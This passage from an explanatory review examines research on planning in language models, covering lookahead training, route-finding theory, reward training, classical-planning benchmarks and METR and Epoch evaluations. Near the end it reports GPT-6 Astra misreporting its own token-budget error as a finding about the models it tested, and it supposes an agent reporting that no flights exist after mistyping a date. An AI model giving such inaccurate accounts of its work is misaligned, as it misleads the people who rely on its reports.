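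*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the training data. Its method, Trelawney, copies a later part of the answer and inserts it between two markers before the first choice. In the example above, the model might learn to write S, then 1 inside the markers, then 7, 1, 5. Half of the examples stay unchanged. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of length 5, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters went from chance to 100% accuracy, even when it wrote no inserted tokens at test time. With two paths of length 10, its accuracy stayed at chance (50%) unless it first wrote a subgoal of its own, which raised accuracy to 91%.

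A result in their appendix matters more for language models. After plain next-token training, without any inserted tokens, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved the graphs with 2 and 5 short paths perfectly, but it still guessed on the two harder graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for this, since earlier training might have taught a model some of the necessary steps. The failure therefore depends on the model as well as the objective. Current models are far larger and can also write out the backward trace before answering, which turns the task into the easy reversed one.

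Other methods add a prediction task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. This was the only method the paper tested that reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths of length 5, where predicting several tokens with separate output layers failed. How methods compare depends on the set-up, though. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes the weaker scores of two rival methods in its comparison to its use of a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas their developers had generated new graphs for every batch.

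### Thinking ahead without writing

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) lets the model look ahead before it commits to a token. Its example is a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell in the row can only hold 3, so the first must hold 1, but a model that writes from left to right has to fill the first cell before it reaches the later one.

Their method, latent lookahead, works in three steps:

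1. At a chosen point, the network feeds its own internal state back in as an extra input, and repeats this a set number of times.
2. Training pushes the first of these states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. The states can all attend to each other, so a conclusion about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one.
3. The model writes only the next token and discards its predictions for the rest.

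They compared it with ordinary training and with pause tokens, dummy inputs that give the network extra computation but no intermediate targets to predict. All the networks had two layers. The task in ProsQA is to identify which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a given starting node.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
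| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

More computation alone can't explain the Sudoku results, because an ordinary network with 32 layers reached only 80.0% on the small puzzles. The maze result is weak evidence, since the gain over ordinary training was six of the 200 test mazes.

Noci and colleagues also used the method to fine-tune two pretrained language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on mathematics and logic. It did about as well as ordinary training, and the models seemed to struggle to learn the lookahead. So the evidence for latent lookahead comes from small networks, each trained on one puzzle. Noci and colleagues suggest using the method during pretraining, which would take a lot of computing time because the repeated steps have to run one after another.

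### Finding routes on a memorised map

In the path-star task, every prompt contains a new graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed graph, which the model has to learn from recorded routes. Each training sequence names a source and a target, then lists a valid route between them. At test time, the model has to produce routes between new pairs.

A good next node $k$ must satisfy two conditions: there is an edge to it from the current node $i$, and one can reach the target $t$ from it. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the score for $k$ is a sum of two learned weights, one for each condition:

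$$\text{score}(k)=W^{M}_{i,k}+W^{V}_{t,k}$$

Wang and colleagues prove that training tends to make the first weight larger for edges that occur in the data than for edges that don't. It also tends to make the second weight larger for nodes that occur on a recorded route to $t$ than for nodes that don't. Training has no such effect for nodes that can be shown to reach $t$ only by joining two recorded routes.

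Suppose the records contain the routes 1–2–3 and 3–4–5, and someone asks the model for a route from 1 to 5. Node 2 has an edge from 1 but never appeared on a route to 5, while node 4 appeared on a route to 5 but has no edge from 1. Each node meets only one of the two conditions, so the model may well jump from 1 to 4, along an edge that doesn't exist.

Trained transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. On graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, they were generally accurate if their internal vectors were large enough for the graph. They were much less accurate on pairs of nodes that required joining several recorded segments, and increasing the number of layers from one to six did not remove the problem. Return-conditioned models showed the same failure to stitch segments together, but this task involved no rewards.

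Wang and colleagues say the model doesn't learn unobserved reachability because doing so would raise the training loss, which seems too strong. If a combination of current node and target never occurs in the data, the loss doesn't constrain the model's prediction for it, as the group's later theory confirms. The prediction then depends on how the network generalises.

A network can sometimes find the first step of a path it has never seen as a whole. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, returned to the path-star graph but had the model memorise a single large one. They trained it on every edge separately, in both directions, and on the first step towards the ends of 75% of the paths. On the other 25%, it chose the correct first node with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

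The explanation is that the network gives the nodes of a path similar internal vectors, even when the training data contain only separate edges. It can then choose the first step by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most like the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of up to ten lookups. This may work less well on the graphs in *ALPINE*, where routes overlap and two nodes can be close together without a one-way route between them. But the result shows that next-token training can connect facts that never occurred together, and that a model may find paths in a graph it has memorised even when it can't do so in a new graph given in the prompt.

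### What reward training adds to route finding

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues extended this theory to training on rewards. They assume that a model's scores depend only on the current node and the target. Under that assumption, the model fits recorded routes best when the probability it gives each next node equals the share of times that node followed the same pair in those routes.

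They then considered policy gradient, the basic form of online training on a model's own answers, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. Each update amounts to supervised training on the valid routes that the model has just written. Any advantage over training on the original records must therefore come from exploration, which can find valid routes that those records lack. In their experiment, accuracy on new pairs fell when they kept training on the old records and rose when they used policy gradient.

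With policy gradient, however, the model's routes kept getting less varied even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, until it produced a single route for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall.

The cause is chance, which nothing corrects. Suppose $n$ next nodes are all valid, with scores $f_1,\dots,f_n$. The distance between an even spread $U$ and the model's choices π is

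$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k}-\frac1n\sum_k f_k-\log n$$

Every choice earns a reward of 1, so each update makes whichever node the model picked more likely. These updates cancel out on average, but the distance is a convex function of the scores, so random changes to them tend to increase it. A route that becomes more likely by chance also gets picked more often.

This result applies to the plain form of the algorithm. With GRPO, the drift should stop once every answer in a group succeeds, because GRPO then makes no update. In the experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

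They also analysed Q-learning, using the model's scores as Q-values. With a reward only for a valid complete route, it collapsed to almost zero accuracy. The assumption about the scores explains why: the current node and target don't reveal whether an earlier step used a nonexistent edge, so the model can't give that step a lower value. Wang and colleagues solved this by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for each nonexistent edge. If training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, the scores converge to

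$$Q(k)=A_{i,k}+R_{t,k}-1$$

where $A_{i,k}$ is 1 if there is an edge from $i$ to $k$, and $R_{t,k}$ is 1 if one can reach $t$ from $k$. Here $R$ is the true reachability, including routes that nobody recorded in full. All valid next nodes get the same score, so variety survives. Q-learning also did better on new pairs than policy gradient, and could learn from routes that the original model had written.

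The guarantee requires trying every combination, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow, and having someone who can check each edge. The experiments used a one-layer transformer on graphs of about 100 nodes, so they explain a mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in a language model.

### Looking inside trained networks

Next-token training encourages a network, to some extent, to represent a later step before taking an earlier one, though a correct answer alone doesn't show that it has done so. In a transformer, later positions draw on the internal states at earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also changes what the network computes earlier. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured this effect by blocking it during training. In an artificial task, the network clearly prepared information for later use. In models of ordinary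 text, most of the information that helped predict later tokens was information the model needed anyway to predict the next one, though preparation specifically for later tokens increased with model size.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a clear case of planning in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its internal state already represented "rabbit", the word it went on to end the line with. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. So the model chose its earlier words to suit a later one, which is planning, if only over a single line. But Claude 3.5 Haiku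 had been through post-training as well as next-token prediction, and the experiment didn't test the base model.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search. In difficult positions, the network's choice of move depended heavily on information stored at the square of the move it would make after that. A simple readout could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy. However, the network had learned by imitating a planner, since it was trained to predict the moves that a search program preferred in games against itself, with wins and losses as the reward.

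In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that had learned the game entirely from rewards, with no built-in search. The researchers could read from the agent's internal state which way it planned to push each box, and by altering that state they could make it follow a different plan. The agent also improved its plans when it had extra time to compute before moving.

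These three cases show that networks can learn to plan internally. None of the networks learned from recorded text alone, so the cases are weak evidence that next-token prediction is enough to teach planning.

### Learning to experiment from a record

Looking ahead can also mean acting to find something out. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation, using records of an expert exploring unknown systems. The expert changed a system's variables one after another, observed the effects, and then used what it had found to pursue a goal. When the trained agent met systems with a new causal structure, it ran its own experiments and used the results.

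Imitation misled the stock trader's imitator but not this agent, because the experiments put the relevant facts into the agent's context. The agent learned a strategy for experimenting, much as Algorithm Distillation copies a strategy for learning. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only on next-word prediction could apply such a strategy to new cases if its prompt included a few examples with explanations. This is direct evidence that passive training can support active experimentation, but in both cases the model learned what to do from someone else's experiments.

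### Recovering the rules of a planning domain

To plan in an unfamiliar situation, a model needs to know what each action requires and what it changes. A model can appear to do well at next-token prediction without this knowledge. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions contained many impossible streets, and the models could fail when given detours.

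Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, got better results with a different kind of training, in which transformers had to predict whether each action in a long random sequence was possible at that point. STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts it makes true or false. To stack block A on block B, for example, the agent must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it.

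The researchers recovered the rules by asking a trained model which facts held after each action, then taking a majority vote over many sequences. An ordinary planning program used these rules to solve new problems. In a puzzle with eight blocks, a standard transformer judged only 24% of longer test sequences entirely correctly, but the planning program solved every problem using rules extracted from the transformer's behaviour on short sequences. A version whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action judged 99.8% of the longer sequences correctly.

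The network had therefore learned usable rules that it couldn't apply reliably over long sequences. But the training data included labels for impossible actions and descriptions of the facts at the start and end of each sequence, so this was not plain next-token prediction. A record of what people did contains neither, and an action missing from it may be impossible, or possible but never chosen. The network also didn't plan in these tests, because the planning program did all the searching.

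## When can a language model serve as a planner?

In Núñez-Molina and colleagues' work on block puzzles, a network supplied the rules and a separate program made the plan. In other systems, a language model can write the whole plan itself, predict the result of each action so that a search program can compare the actions, or propose plans for another program to check.

An example shows what can go wrong with each. A traveller has €600 for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel room. Rooms are nearly sold out, so the traveller must book one today, but can't buy the flight until tomorrow, when an employer confirms the day off. The room costs €240 without a refund or €270 with free cancellation. The flight costs €280 today but has a one-in-five chance of costing €400 tomorrow, which would exceed the budget with either room.

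If the fare rises, the traveller stays at home and loses the price of a non-refundable room, which averages €48 over both outcomes. The cancellable room costs €30 more only if the trip goes ahead, which averages €24. The cancellable room is therefore the better choice, but only because the fare might rise tomorrow.

### Writing the plan directly

The simplest approach is to describe the trip in a prompt and carry out whatever plan the model writes. The traveller doesn't have to state the problem formally, so they can add that the flight shouldn't leave too early and let the model work out what that means. But a language model on its own is neither what planning researchers call sound (producing only valid plans) nor complete (finding a plan whenever one exists).

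A model that imitates recorded trips may also choose the wrong room. People whose fare rose never completed a trip, so the €240 room looks like a safe bargain among the cheapest completed trips. This is the luck problem of return conditioning. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could avoid the mistake by comparing the two rooms first, but it would then be doing its own search in the text.

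### Predicting consequences for a search

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao and colleagues give the search to a separate algorithm. They prompt a language model to act as a world model, which predicts the next state after an action. Given the state "cancellable room booked, €330 left" and the action "buy the €280 flight", it would write "room and flight booked, €50 left". Their method, Reasoning via Planning, explores these predicted states with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

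1. Follow the most promising actions from the current state to the edge of what the search has explored.
2. Add new actions there, with the state that the model predicts for each.
3. Continue the simulation to estimate the reward.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the way.

The usual rule for "most promising" is to pick the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

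where $Q$ is the action's average reward so far, $N$ counts visits to the state or action, and $w$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. The whole search takes place in predicted text, without any contact with the real environment.

This avoids predictor-policy incoherence, because the search makes the later choices itself instead of predicting that a typical traveller will make them. It can also account for luck. If the search samples tomorrow's fare many times for each room, it will find that the cancellable one is better on average, provided the model's predicted fares are about right.

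One drawback of planning with a language model is the computation it requires. With five actions to choose from at each of six steps, there are 15,625 possible sequences. Tree search examines only some of them, but it still calls the model many times for a single plan.

The other drawback is that the search can select plans that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Suppose that one candidate plan in a hundred would work, and that the model correctly predicts its success but also predicts success for 5% of the others. About six plans in a hundred then look successful, and only one of them would work, so a plan that succeeds in simulation has about a 17% chance of working, however thorough the search.

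A program can plan a conversation in the same way. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) describes an agent that plans using its beliefs about other agents as well as its predictions of future states. The traveller's program could draft several messages to the hotel, have a language model predict the manager's reply to each, and send the message with the best predicted result. A base model seems well suited to predicting the replies, since only the search needs to use the goal.

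But the predictions can still suffer from the auto-suggestive delusion. People who tell a hotel that they have found a cheaper room usually have, and can prove it if the manager asks. A model trained on their messages would overestimate how well the same claim works for a traveller who has no other offer.

### Proposing plans for a checker

In the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue for a smaller role, in which the language model proposes a plan and an external checker that is guaranteed to be correct tests it against a formal description of the problem. If the plan fails, the model gets the checker's report and tries again. Only plans that pass reach the user, so the combined system is sound even though the model can propose incorrect plans.

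Kambhampati and colleagues think that many claims about language models' planning ability confuse general knowledge about planning with executable plans. Knowing that a trip needs a flight and a room, and that rooms sell out, is useful. But an executable plan also needs every date and price to be right, which the external program has to check.

The system still depends on the model to come up with a valid plan. Suppose the model gets each step right 90% of the time. A 20-step plan is then entirely correct 12% of the time, so it takes about eight attempts on average, but a 100-step plan would take nearly 38,000. If a checker reports the first faulty step, and the model can keep everything before that step and redo the rest, a 100-step plan needs only about 11 corrections on average, as long as no early step leads to a dead end.

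Someone also has to write the formal description, and the checker can only test what that description contains. A program that adds up today's prices would approve both rooms for the Lisbon trip, since either plan fits the budget. To reject the non-refundable room, it would need the probability that the fare will rise and what the traveller would lose if it did.

A language model can also write a program instead of a plan. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tests programs that either choose actions directly or estimate the value of a state for a search. The programs that choose actions were faster on simple problems, while search with the value estimates solved harder ones. The programs were competitive with conventional planners in easy domains. One program covers every problem of the same kind, so the language model doesn't have to run again for each one.

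### Formal planning tests, 2022 to 2026

Planning researchers have long used programs now called classical planners for such problems. They write the problems in a standard language, PDDL, which describes actions much as STRIPS does, so a program can check any proposed plan.

*PlanBench* (2022) turned problems of this kind into a test for language models. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, yet GPT-4 failed most of them. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but gives the actions and facts unrelated names. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, but language models solved at most a few percent of these problems.

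The first reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write out their reasoning before answering, did much better. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 247 of 600 disguised problems when the prompt included one worked example. It took about 82 seconds per problem, roughly 300 times as long as the classical planner Fast Downward, which solved all 600. The performance of o1-preview also fell quickly as plans got longer. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of disguised ones, and 94% and 52% in a delivery domain.

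In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward and concluded that the models still needed classical planners alongside them to perform consistently.

That conclusion soon became outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The paper was first published in November 2025 and later updated with newer models. Its problems are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. An established checking program tested every plan. The disguised version of the problems replaced every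 name with a random string.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a common classical baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

It's fairer to say that the best model matched the best planner than that it beat it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery problems with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that scores from a single attempt can vary by several problems. Someone who picked the best of the three tested planners for each domain would also have solved 253. Matching the best planner still contradicts the claim that language models can't plan, if planning means producing valid plans for unfamiliar problems. Stronger models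 have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains in its written reasoning from their structure, such as a grid with boxes to push. Corrêa and colleagues point out that earlier exposure to similar problems may have helped there, but this doesn't explain the result. With random names, the model solved seven fewer problems across these four domains than with ordinary names, and also seven fewer across the other four.

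### Does solving a planning problem require planning?

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. That recipe always works and doesn't require comparing possible futures. Any valid plan counted in this test, however long, so a model could score well in some domains by carrying out a good recipe without mistakes. The models did best in domains with repetitive actions. Three of them solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the agent seems to need only to pick up every spanner before going to the gate to use them.

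Results in the other domains are mixed. In Sokoban, which requires looking ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini also trailed by 36 to 45 in an elevator domain where it is enough to deliver passengers one at a time, so plan length may matter as much as the need for foresight. Gemini led by 25 to 21 in Floortile, where a recipe would have to take later moves into account because robots can't cross tiles they have already painted and can block their own way.

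Finding the shortest plan is much harder than finding any valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest. Likewise, many combinations of flight and room for the trip fit within €600, but only one is the cheapest.

Classical planners also need far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

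These results don't show that next-token prediction is enough for planning. The successful models had all been trained heavily on rewards, and they wrote out long reasoning before answering. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 likely came from its training on problems that require reasoning. That's plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and GPT-4.1 isn't a base model.

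A better comparison would test one network on the same problems before and after its reward training, both with and without written reasoning. The base model should also get many attempts, since the checker can pick out a valid plan. In the pass@k experiments on mathematics, base models caught up with their reward-trained versions when they had enough attempts. The result might differ for long plans, because a model that makes even occasional mistakes would need an impractical number of attempts to get hundreds of steps right.

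### Planning over hours of work

Formal problems state every relevant fact in the prompt, and nothing changes while the model is thinking. This is less often true of long practical tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and a November update with much longer and more open-ended tasks found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from the update that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

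The trend is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could therefore be anything from about 4 to 23. Human hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

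An agent can work through a long task without planning far ahead if its environment reports errors, just as a programmer can work for days by fixing whichever test fails next. These results are therefore good evidence that models can pursue a goal through many steps, but weaker evidence that they choose early steps for their effect on later ones.

Models have more trouble when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

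The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested models on its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria a human employee would have to meet. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on open-ended tasks. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

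In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although they were evidence that its own plan was faulty.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

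### What would the Lisbon trip require?

The trip has only a few steps, but in some ways it is a harder test than a formal problem. How far one can trust a model to plan it depends on five conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Similar successes in the data.** People have written a great deal about booking trips, so a model will know the usual steps. The random-name experiments are direct evidence that familiarity helps, though it matters less for stronger models. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. We can only infer that a model would cope equally well with an unfamiliar combination of fares, dates and rooms.

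The traveller chooses the room but has no influence on the fare. For policies conditioned on returns, proofs and experiments show how chance can make a bad choice look good. The claim that a language model would pick the wrong room for the same reason is an inference, and the formal tests can't settle it because actions in those tests always have the same effects. A sensible precaution is to ask for a plan that depends on tomorrow's fare: book the cancellable room, then buy the flight if it costs €330 or less tomorrow, and otherwise cancel the room.

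**No hidden information behind the recorded choices.** Many people who book a non-refundable room already know that they have the day off and can buy the flight within minutes. If the records leave this out, the room looks safer than it is for someone still waiting for permission. Douglas and colleagues' padlock experiment is direct evidence of this error in a small transformer, but it is an inference that a large model booking trips would make the same error. The prompt should help if it states that the employer hasn't confirmed yet, because the model then doesn't have to guess the traveller's situation.

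**Feedback during execution.** The cancellable room is only worth the extra €30 if the agent checks the fare tomorrow and cancels in time. The argument for feedback is strong, but neither METR's results nor Epoch's compare the same agent with and without it, so how much it helps on tasks like this can only be inferred. GPT-6 Astra misread its token budget, which is direct evidence that an agent can misread feedback. Similarly, an agent could mistype the travel date, see an empty results page and report that there are no flights.

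**A way to check the plan.** A program can confirm that the plan stays within €600 and that the dates match. This condition has the strongest direct evidence. A formal checker rejects every invalid plan, and METR and Epoch both found that models do worse on tasks whose results are harder to check. But that gap has two possible causes. A checker catches mistakes as the agent works, and it also lets developers train models with rewards, which produced much of the progress in coding and mathematics. A model may therefore do well on checkable tasks even when no checker is running. No program can verify whether a 5 a.m. departure is worth saving €40, so the agent should ask the traveller before it pays.
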